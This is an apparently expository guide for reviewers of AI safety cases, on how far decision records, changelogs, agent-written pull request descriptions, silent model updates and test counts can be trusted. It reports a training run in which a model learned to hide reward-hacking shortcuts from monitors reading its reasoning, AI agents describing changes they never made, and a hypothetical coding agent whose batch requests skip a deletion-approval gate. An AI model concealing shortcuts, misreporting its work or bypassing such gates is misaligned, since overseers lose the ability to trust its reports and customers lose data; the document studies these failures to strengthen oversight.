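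The coefficients are the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three records out of 59. The solution is *p* = 0.126, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 12.6% of the records are wrong, which is far from the maker's claim. To allow three mismatches and still support "under 5%", the reviewer would have needed to plan for a sample of 153. Drawing extra records after a disappointing result and stopping once the numbers look better makes the stated confidence level invalid.

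Some records will also be impossible to check from the code alone. If that is true of a quarter of the sample, as it was of the models' labels in Su's study, about 15 of the 59 records will need other evidence. Setting them aside leaves 44. If all 44 match, the reviewer can claim only that the mismatch rate is under 6.6%, and only for decisions that can be checked from the code. Counting the undecided records as matches would be worse, because the reviewer would be passing them without knowing whether they match.

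The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every mismatch. Marco-o1 caught 57 of the 65 decisions that people had judged non-compliant, or 88%. With a checker of that quality, a clean sample of 59 supports a mismatch rate under 5.7%. The reviewer should also draw the sample personally from the complete list and write down what counts as a mismatch before opening the first record, because otherwise it's easy to accept a record that is only roughly right.

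A sample with no errors is only weak evidence that any particular record is correct. A draw of 59 records from 400 has only a 15% chance of including ADR 22. If ADR 22 were the only wrong record, the maker's claim would be true, but customers could still lose their data. The reviewer should therefore check every record that the safety case relies on, and use the sample to judge how far to trust the rest.

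### Who wrote the record, and when

The claim that the gate was part of the design depends partly on the team having written ADR 22 before the code. The record is dated 9 February 2026, and pull request 318 followed on 2 March. Most teams keep such files in Git, a version-control program that records a name and date with each commit. The author's own computer supplies both, and the author can also set the date by hand. An engineer could write ADR 22 in June and backdate it to 9 February in less than a minute, without breaking into any system.

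Git makes it harder to alter history unnoticed. It computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes every identifier after it. Anyone who kept an earlier copy would see the difference, but a reviewer who receives only one copy of the repository has nothing to compare it with.

A digital signature adds some assurance about who signed the record. If the author signs the commit with a private key, a reader can verify that the holder of that key signed exactly this text. The signature also covers the date, but the author can sign a false date. It does not show who wrote the text, since people can sign what a colleague or a language model drafted.

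The team needs a clock it doesn't control to show when a record was written. It can send a digital fingerprint of the record to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the result without seeing the record. This proves that the record existed by that time. The record could still be older, and the team could also have timestamped an undisclosed second version with the opposite decision. An easier substitute is the repository host's log of when each commit reached its servers, provided that the reviewer gets the log from the host and not from the team.

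An independent timestamp from February would therefore show that the text of ADR 22 existed before the team merged pull request 318. It couldn't rule out that somebody already had a working gate on a laptop. Without an outside date, the reviewer has only the team's word for the 9 February date. That may be good enough for a minor claim, but it would not be for an investigation into what the company knew before an accident.

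Names on decision records have also become harder to interpret now that AI tools draft many of the records. The practitioners in the focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues insisted that a person must remain accountable for what the AI produces, so the person named on a record may be accountable for it without having written it. Van Heesch and colleagues also describe "fly-by approval", in which people confirm an agent's requests as automatically as they dismiss cookie banners. The reviewer should ask for the AI's draft as well as the accepted version. Substantial corrections are fairly good evidence that someone read the draft, whereas a draft accepted without changes may have been excellent or may not have been read.

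Gupta and colleagues show that language models can write a finished decision record from its title alone. Of the four models they tested this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 1,123 tokens, or word fragments, about twice the 527 of the human originals. When the researchers also supplied the project's last three records, the average fell to 680 and the text came closer to what the humans had written. Excessive length is therefore not a dependable sign of AI authorship. The researchers scored the output by its resemblance to the original record, which does not measure whether its reasons were true.

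This makes a well-written record weaker evidence of the team's deliberations. When an engineer had to spend an hour writing up the context, the alternatives and the consequences, a thorough record suggested that somebody had thought about them. Now a team that never discussed the alternatives can have an equally thorough record. In terms of Bloomfield and Rushby's test, a thorough record has become almost as likely if the team didn't deliberate as if it did.

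Gupta and colleagues suggest filling gaps in old collections with generated records. These may well help new developers, but a reviewer would need each one to be labeled as a reconstruction and to show the date it was actually written.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

According to ADR 22, the team rejected the safer design, in which only the gate has permission to delete, because it would slow down every command. Suppose the real reason was that the safer design would take six weeks to build, and the sales staff had promised a customer a demonstration in March. This would not affect a claim about how release 4.2 behaves, since the gate catches the same commands either way. It would matter for a claim that the team chose the safest practicable design, because a demonstration in March doesn't justify keeping the weaker design in June.

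In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements make a respectable argument for tidying up the reasons behind a software design. They accept that nobody derives every design step rationally from the requirements, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts only once they are building, people make mistakes, and some bring a favourite idea from their last project. They still want teams to write the documents they would have produced if the process had been rational, and to correct them whenever they find an error. Even if the design process is messy, "the final documentation will be rational and accurate".

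They compare this with mathematics, where mathematicians publish a polished proof and not how they found it. The comparison works well for a maintainer, who wants to understand the design as it is and doesn't need a record of abandoned ideas. It also works for a reviewer judging whether a reason is good. Anyone can measure whether separate permissions would slow down the coding agent, just as anyone can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

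A rationalised record is much less useful as history. It would read the same whether the team considered an alternative before building or first thought of it while writing the document. Parnas and Clements do ask designers to record the options they considered and rejected, and why, which is useful if the writers list only options that they actually considered at the time. But correcting the documents as errors come to light removes the evidence of what the team used to believe, whereas Nygard's rule of superseding old records preserves that evidence. A document of the kind Parnas and Clements recommend is not dishonest as long as its readers know how the team wrote it, but it will mislead an auditor who thinks it was written as the decisions were made.

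Parnas and Clements expected people who had taken part in the design to do the tidying. AI tools now do it with a transcript as their only record of the discussion. In *GADR*, Da Silva and Gama (2026) tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that turns meeting recordings into decision records in Nygard's format. One step extracts possible decisions from the transcript, another criticises them, and a third fills out the explanation with material from the web and from a library of other projects' decision records. They tried it on five real meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers.

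The system found about 18 of the 23 decisions that experienced architects had identified in the transcripts. But for an online shooting game, it wrote that the network had to support "500 concurrent connections" and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody in the meeting had mentioned either number. Da Silva and Gama traced them to a decision record from an unrelated project, which the system had retrieved because it seemed similar. Another record contained an unsupported claim of "93% industry adoption". A reviewer who found the 500-connection figure in a safety case might take it for a design limit and ask whether the tests had reached it.

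The system also recorded tentative ideas as accepted decisions. The game team had discussed a way of organising the code, and the system recorded a firmer choice than the team had made. It did the same with a Python script that the students in another meeting had discussed only as a possibility. This is a serious fault because a record's status line is supposed to show what the team agreed.

Asking the participants to approve the records didn't solve the problem. They agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 assessments, although the architects' review found clear faults. The questionnaire asked about the decision, clarity and completeness of each record, so participants could approve the general content without checking each figure against the transcript. They also knew their own projects, and may have filled in missing details from memory or excused wrong ones. Da Silva and Gama conclude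 that the output should remain a draft until somebody has reviewed it. The reviewer needs the transcript and the retrieved material, because the false figure looks plausible in the finished record.

Other tools start with the decision and generate reasons for it afterwards. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 design problems from public programming forums, with the chosen solutions and the reasons people had given for them. They gave five language models each problem and its solution, and asked for the reasons. Depending on the method, the models recovered between 63% and 72% of the human reasons, but only 27% to 28% of the reasons they produced matched ones the humans had given. The humans had typically offered fewer than three reasons each, so a model that wrote a longer list was bound to include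 many that nobody had mentioned. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were already old in 2025, and newer ones might do better.

Zhou and colleagues judged most of the additional reasons helpful, and only 1.6% to 3.2% of the arguments potentially misleading. That is a good result for a designer, but in an account of why a team acted, even a sound and helpful argument is false if nobody had thought of it at the time. If an AI tool had written ADR 22 from its title and the finished gate, it might have supplied a reason like "this would slow down every command."

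False reasons can also come from pressure on the writer. In October 2026 Google reported an example from training a language model. Such models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on this written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Anyone counting only the admissions would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned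 shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline in admissions. The first run was small, though, and not part of any production model.

Pressure on engineers' accounts of their decisions could likewise change the accounts without changing the conduct. If auditors mark down every decision record that mentions a deadline, engineers will learn to leave deadlines out, and deadlines will still shape designs. The percentages don't apply to engineers, though, because engineers know when they are leaving something out and some will refuse, whereas training adjusts a model towards whatever scores better, without the model needing to intend anything. The result applies more directly to AI agents that write records of their own work, if their developers have trained them to produce records that reviewers like.

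A reviewer who needs the real reasons should therefore look for what engineers wrote before they had a reviewer in mind, such as chat messages, bug reports and meeting notes. Decision records often point to these. Gupta and colleagues found records that replaced the explanation with a link to a wiki page or an issue tracker, which is inconvenient for a newcomer but useful to an investigator if the link still works. The reviewer can also ask what other evidence should exist if the stated reason were true. If speed decided the choice in ADR 22, somebody probably measured or at least estimated the delay before 9 February. If the only trace from that week is a message reading "no time for separate permissions before the demo", the reviewer has learned why the team chose the weaker design and that the engineers thought they could build the safer one.

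## Checking a changelog against what actually changed

Because the engineers had no time to set up separate permissions, the coding agent kept its own permission to delete. Any feature the team has added since then can therefore remove data without approval, unless somebody remembered to send its commands through the gate. The changelog is the quickest place to look for such features:

> 4.2 (8 June 2026)
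>
> Added: The agent can run database migrations.
>
> Changed: Batch operations are faster.
>
> Fixed: The approval gate now holds commands that empty a table.

Each changelog entry is evidence that somebody noticed a change, described it and tied it to a version. This helps a reviewer find out when a feature arrived or whether the team knew about it. But the safety case also depends on no other change in the release having created a new way for deletion to happen, and a changelog can't show that it is complete. To check for unlisted changes, the reviewer has to compare the releases directly.

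### Comparing two releases

The comparison should start from the software that customers received. Git takes seconds to list every line of source code that differs between 4.1 and 4.2. The reviewer should also compare the settings files, permissions and third-party packages. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious commit in 2018 added a new package to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, under a message describing a routine update. The package contained hidden code that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and it went unnoticed for months. A comparison of event-stream's own code would have shown little more than the new package's name.

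Next, the reviewer groups the differences into changes of behaviour and looks for a changelog entry that covers each one. A single pull request may contain several such changes, so it helps to count an entry as covering a change only if someone who had read the entry could have predicted that change. This produces a list of changes with no entry and a list of entries with no matching change. The first list will usually be long, since many teams deliberately leave internal changes out of their changelogs. The reviewer can shorten it by keeping only the changes that could affect a claim in the safety case.

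For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Difference between 4.1 and 4.2 | Changelog entry | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run scripts that alter a database | "The agent can run database migrations" | The gate covers every route to deletion |
| File operations go to the storage service in groups | "Faster batch operations" | None |
| A group can include deletes, which skip the gate | None | The gate covers every route to deletion |
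| The agent keeps its logs for 7 days instead of 90 | None | The gate works |
| None found | "The approval gate now holds commands that empty a table" | The gate covers every route to deletion |

In release 4.1, the agent deleted 50 files by sending 50 delete commands, and the gate held them. In 4.2, it packs copies, moves and deletes into one request so that the storage service can handle them together. The gate checks for commands named "delete", but the packed request is named "batch", so it passes through and the storage service deletes the files without anyone's approval.

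The entry "Faster batch operations" is true, and an engineer working on speed may never have thought about the confirmation gate. A reviewer who matched whole pull requests to entries would match this one to that entry and look no further. A reviewer applying the stricter rule would catch the omission, because nobody could predict from the entry that the agent would stop asking before it deletes files.

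The reviewer can also list every call that can remove or overwrite stored data in releases 4.1 and 4.2, then compare the two lists. If they contain 30 and 32 calls, the two new ones are probably the migrations and the batch request. The reviewer can then ask the agent to delete 50 files in a test account and see whether an approval request appears. A test with one file might miss the problem if the agent still uses the old command for single files.

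The entry about emptying a table has no matching change because the team merged that fix in May and reverted it four days before the release, after it broke something else. The entry stayed in the changelog because whoever compiled it worked from a list of merged pull requests. Keeping the logs for less time destroys evidence that the safety case needs, though it doesn't delete any customer's data.

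The check should compare the newer release with the last one that somebody reviewed, which may be several versions back. Medical device and car regulators have their own rules on version histories and updates.

### What people leave out

Human-written release notes can omit most of what changed. *An Empirical Study of Software Release Notes* (Abebe, Ali and Hassan, 2016) compared eight release notes from three open-source systems with the features, improvements and bug fixes in each release. The notes listed between 6% and 26% of these changes, from 7 of 113 in Solr 3.6 to 65 of 253 in Hadoop 0.18.0. Bug fixes were less likely to appear than new features.

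*SmartNote* (2025), which presents a tool for generating release notes, applies this range to "most release notes". Eight notes are too few to support that claim, especially since Abebe and colleagues left out notes that list every change. But they also read ten notes from ten systems more closely, and nine of those listed only some of the changes. A reviewer should expect release notes to omit changes, but shouldn't assume a particular omission rate for a product.

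Readers' complaints show a similar pattern. Wu, He and colleagues (2022) sorted 909 reports and requests about release notes in *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub*. Among those about content, 157 concerned completeness and 94 concerned correctness, about half of them wrong or broken links. The most common omission was a breaking change, meaning one that stops users' existing software from working. People notice a missing breaking change because their upgrade fails, but they may not notice a weakened safeguard until they need it, so complaints are a poor guide to how often release notes omit weakened safeguards.

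Commit messages are closer to the code, but they have gaps too. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, read 1,597 messages from five active Java projects and judged whether each one explained what had changed and why. About 44% fell short: 28% gave no reason, 12% didn't describe the change, and 4% did neither. The judges were fairly lenient, since they accepted a link to an issue report as a reason and excused anything that was easy to infer from the code. The share of messages containing both parts ranged from 42% to 82% across projects. The study measured whether the information was present, so a message that passed could still be wrong.

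### Descriptions written by AI agents

AI agents now write many pull request descriptions, and teams may compile changelogs from them. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, all from public projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They scored each description from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the code:

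> score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file type part measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions. The task type part measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. File type has the most weight because it is the easiest to verify. For example, a description that mentions new tests is wrong if no test file changed. Gong and colleagues treated any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 of them, or 1.7%.

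| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% |

Many of the mismatched pull requests never reached a release. Projects accepted 28.3% of them and 80.0% of the others, so only 115 of the 18,397 accepted pull requests (0.6%) were mismatched. They accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for pull requests that contain no code and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of the 234 were plans that the agent never carried out.

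They also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was unfinished or boilerplate text. These shares partly reflect how the researchers found the cases. Of the 974 pull requests they read, 374 were selected because they scored below 0.61, and the score is better at catching claims about untouched files than at catching omissions. A long enough description of the batch change that named the right files would have scored well without mentioning deletes, so omissions may make up more than 22.0% of all mismatches.

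To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision was 0.742, meaning that 74.2% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, meaning that it found 54.8% of the real ones. It is tempting to use these figures to correct the 1.7%:

> 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 mismatches, or 2.4%

This would be reasonable for a random sample, but the researchers stratified the 600 by agent, task type and score. They drew from each group separately, and low scores ended up over-represented. The published figures fit a sample with 42 real mismatches, of which the score flagged 23, along with 8 false alarms. That makes 31 flags in 600, or 5.2%, three times the rate in the full set.

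The other 19 real mismatches were among the 569 sampled pull requests that the score had passed. It passed 22,841 in the full set, so scaling up gives about 763 missed mismatches. Adding the roughly 301 real ones among the 406 it flagged brings the total to about 1,064, or 4.6%. This estimate isn't reliable either. It would be too high if most of the 19 scored just above 0.61 and the sample contained unusually many pull requests with such scores. A proper correction would multiply the mismatch rate in each group by the group's size in the full set, then add up the results. Without that, 1.7% is only the share that the score flagged. It also leaves out partial mismatches, which the researchers counted as matches for this purpose but a safety reviewer would want to know about.

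People may describe their changes no more accurately than agents do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans, all from the same collection. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to the code on all four of the paper's measures. On one, which compares meaning, the averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans. However, a description can be similar to the code and still be inaccurate, because "adds an approval check" and "removes an approval check" are very similar. When Gong and colleagues used a measure of this general kind to detect mismatches, only 8.3% of what it flagged in the labelled sample was a real mismatch.

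A colleague's approval of a change does not show that anyone checked its description against the code. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that agents describe their changes in distinct styles, and that these styles are associated with how quickly reviewers respond and whether they merge the change.

Language models can do some of the checking. Zhang and colleagues gave six open models about 52,000 commit messages with the matching code changes, after using another model to falsify about 20,000 of the messages. The six models caught 64% of the false messages on average, based on the detection rates listed for each type of falsehood. Their summary gives the figure as 86%, but that appears to be the share of accurate messages that the models correctly passed. Kimi-K2, the best at spotting false messages, caught 94% of those that claimed an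 extra change and 85% of those that left one out, but only 67% of those that gave a false purpose. Newer models probably do better. Even so, a reviewer would learn more by asking a model a specific question, such as which changes in 4.2 can remove data, than by asking whether a message looks accurate.

### Reasons stored with the code

*Lore*, the March 2026 proposal for keeping design reasoning with each code change, would add labelled lines to the end of a commit message. For the batch change they might read:

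> Send file operations in groups to stay under the storage service's limit
>
> Constraint: The service accepts 100 requests a second
>
> Rejected: Sending requests in parallel | exceeds the same limit
>
> Tested: Copying and moving 10,000 files
>
> Not-tested: Deleting files

The last line would lead a reviewer to the problem. Git can already search for lines in this format, so one command could collect every "Not-tested" line between two releases. The reasons would also stay attached to the change they explain, unlike those in a separate decision record.

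But every line is optional, and an engineer who had forgotten about the gate could honestly write only "Tested: Mixed batches of 10,000 files". Ivan Stetsenko, who proposed the format, expects AI agents to write most of these lines, which creates the same risk of invented reasons as in decision records. Stetsenko concedes that the format "does not solve the trust problem" but argues that it makes trust easier to audit.

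Stetsenko has not yet tested the idea. He suggests a six-month trial with two teams that would measure things like how often AI agents complete their tasks and how often they propose an approach the team has already rejected. The trial would show whether the format helps developers, but testing whether it helps an outside reviewer find an unsafe change would require a different experiment, perhaps one with faults planted in the code.

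### Changes outside the code

An AI product's behaviour can also change while its code and version number stay the same. The team may replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with a set trained on different data. It may also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each request, or adjust a filter. If the coding agent's gate reads its list of forbidden commands from the maker's server, an employee could shorten that list without building a new release. The reviewer therefore needs dated copies of the weights, system prompt, filters and command list from the live system. A digital fingerprint of the weights will show that they have changed, but the reviewer needs new tests to find out how this affected the model's behaviour.

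Developers rarely document prompt changes well, even when they keep the prompts with the code. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public repositories. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62, about one in 15 of all the messages, gave any detail. Many of these commits also added a feature, and the developer may have thought only the feature was worth describing. A reviewer who relied on the messages could easily miss the removal of a sentence telling the agent to ask before deleting.

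Sometimes the company itself hasn't approved the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

If the product uses another company's model, that company can change the model while keeping the model's name, much as General Motors changed an ignition switch without changing the part number. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies offer their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the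 researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes.

Faults in the infrastructure around a model can also matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

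Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach in 2025 returned probabilities, so their newer method needs only the model's replies. With randomness set to its minimum, a model starts its reply to most prompts with the same token every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't alter that token. For a few prompts, two first tokens are almost exactly tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send many random ones three times each and keep those that get different first tokens. Later they resend the prompts they kept and check whether the pattern of first tokens has changed.

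A reviewer could collect such prompts on the day of the safety tests and repeat them every week. If the responses shifted, the reviewer would have a reason to run the safety tests again, but still wouldn't know what the supplier had done. In the coding agent's case, a new model couldn't get past a gate that covered every route, but it might use batch requests far more often than the old one.

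## Working out what a test count shows

Running the safety tests again produces another test count. Suppose the coding agent's maker has closed the gaps in the approval gate, and its next release arrives with this line:

> Release 4.3 (24 August 2026): 2,400 deletion tests run, 2,400 passed.

In each test, the agent gets a task that should lead it to delete something, and the test passes if no data disappears before a person approves. The maker still claims that at most one destructive command in a million gets past the gate without approval. How far 2,400 passes support this claim depends on how the team chose, ran and marked the tests.

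### The best case

Assume that the tests are as good as tests can be. The team drew 2,400 deletions at random from everything customers will do with release 4.3, no result depends on any other, and the marking is perfect. As with the random sample of decision records, the 95% upper bound on the gate's failure rate *p* is the value at which *n* tests would all pass only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
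>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 2,400 tests the bound is 3/2,400, or 0.125%. That allows up to 1,250 unapproved deletions in a million, but the maker has promised no more than one.

The bound is not an estimate, and the gate may never fail. But a gate that failed once in 10,000 deletions, 100 times as often as promised, would still have a 79% chance of passing all 2,400 tests. A clean result is therefore only slightly more likely from a gate that meets the claim than from that one, so it is weak evidence by Bloomfield and Rushby's test.

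Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. A team that wants to allow for one failure needs to plan for about 4.7 million tests.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

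Developers sometimes hope to save time by recording how the failure rate drops with each bug fix and extrapolating from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program went from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on 0.08% as the experimenters removed bugs. They extrapolated that the program would be reliable enough only after 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

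In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human driving in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

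They also expected claims about more common events to be easier to support, since a few million faultless miles could be enough for a claim about injuries or crashes. Experience with driverless taxis fits this. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. This evidence comes from large-scale road use, so it couldn't have informed the original decision to allow the cars on the road.

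The approval gate is easier to test than a car or an aircraft because its target is a rate per command, and a computer can issue test commands quickly. At a tenth of a second each, three million tests of the gate alone would take three and a half days. If the agent's language model has to work through a one-minute task for each test, the same tests would take nearly six years on one machine or about two days on 1,000. That is expensive but possible. Finding three million deletions that resemble what customers do, and marking them accurately, would be much harder. If the marking catches only half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles.

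### When failures come together

To get the 2,400 deletions for release 4.3, the team wrote 60 situations, such as clearing out an old project folder, and had a program make 40 variants of each by changing names, file types and wording. If the variants of a situation always pass or fail together, the team has really run only 60 tests. The bound is then 3/60, or about 5%, which would allow 50,000 unapproved deletions in a million.

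Variants usually overlap less than that. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per situation and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team at Google of questions that are easy for people, reports *r* between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. With 40 variants per situation, the 2,400 tests would then be equivalent to between about 530 and 270 independent ones, for a bound of roughly 0.6% to 1.1%. These values are only a rough guide to the coding agent, because the benchmark's questions involved tasks such as counting objects in pictures. The maker's own results can't supply a better value, because all 2,400 tests passed, leaving no failures to check for clustering.

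The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. They then calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
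| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, which shows how much a test count depends on how repeated tries are scored. The scores don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. A single run can easily miss these occasional failures.

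Suppose an agent handles a task safely 90% of the time. If a test passes when any one of four runs succeeds, the agent passes it 99.99% of the time. If all four must succeed, it passes 66% of the time. The lenient rule may suit a tool whose user can pick the best of four drafts, but it doesn't suit an agent that could delete a customer's data, because the customer can't choose a different run afterwards.

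The maker can multiply the failure rates of two checks only if the checks fail independently. Three thousand clean tests would support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the gate. If the maker added a second model that inspects every command for unapproved deletions, and it also passed 3,000 tests, multiplying the two rates would give one in a million from 6,000 tests instead of three million. But if the failures cluster, so that the second model misses the same commands as the gate, the combined rate could still be one in 1,000.

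Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for aircraft software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI models from different companies also share weaknesses. In one family of Kelly and colleagues' spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong runs, while the other three variants produced 11 in total. The maker would therefore have to test the gate and the second model as a pair, and would again need three million tests.

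### Tests unlike real use

None of the 60 situations came from a customer. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) emphasise that software's reliability depends on how people use it, so a reliability estimate needs an "operational profile", a description of how often each kind of use occurs. They distinguish testing to estimate reliability from testing to find faults. A team looking for faults rightly concentrates on strange and difficult cases, but its pass rate is then weak evidence of how reliable the software is in ordinary use. Most engineering teams write tests to find faults and to notice when a later change brings one back.

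The reviewer can allow for untested kinds of use by assuming the worst about them. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for a car's stop-sign detector, which engineers have tested on German roads but which may cross into France. If *s* is the share of use that the tests don't represent, and the system might fail every time there, the overall bound becomes:

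> p ≤ (bound from testing) × (1 − s) + s

In their example, the detector may miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs. If 0.05% of use falls outside the tested conditions, testing has to show a miss rate of no more than about 0.15%. For the coding agent, if one deletion in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the bound rises from 0.125% to about 0.225%, or 2,250 in a million. The maker's claim is far more sensitive to untested cases than the detector's, because if they make up more than one deletion in a million, no number of passes can support the claim in this way. Kläs and colleagues note that *s* usually can't come from statistics alone, so somebody has to estimate it, preferably pessimistically.

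Some teams add a figure for code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. It is good at showing what nobody has tested, since a line that never runs can't reveal a fault. High coverage is less informative. A test that copied 50 files would have been enough for the batch code in release 4.2 to count as covered, even if nobody had tried a batch of deletes. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and checked how many planted faults each set caught. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault finding. In 2020 a group of researchers that included Holmes argued that holding the number of tests fixed was the wrong way to make this comparison, so the strength of the link is still in dispute. Line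 coverage is nearly useless for the agent's language model, because almost the same code runs whatever the prompt.

### Tests that changed along the way

A count may also combine results from different versions. Suppose the team ran 2,100 of the deletion tests in July, then switched to a new language model and ran the remaining 300 on it. For the system that customers now have, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The July results may still support a claim about the gate's own code if the team can show that the code hasn't changed.

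Failed tests can also be left out of the count. Suppose the team originally ran 2,412 tests, 12 failed, and an engineer removed those 12 tests as faulty. Both numbers in "2,400 run, 2,400 passed" are then correct. With the failures restored, the upper bound is about 0.8%, more than six times the bound without them. If the team had repaired the gate and rerun the same 2,412 tests, a perfect score would mostly show that the 12 known failures no longer occurred. The repaired version needs new tests from the same source before the 3/*n* rule applies to it again.

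The engineer may have been right about the 12 tests, because faulty tests are common even in well-known collections. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and experts had already screened them for bad tests. A model writes a fix for each problem, and the project's tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another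 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

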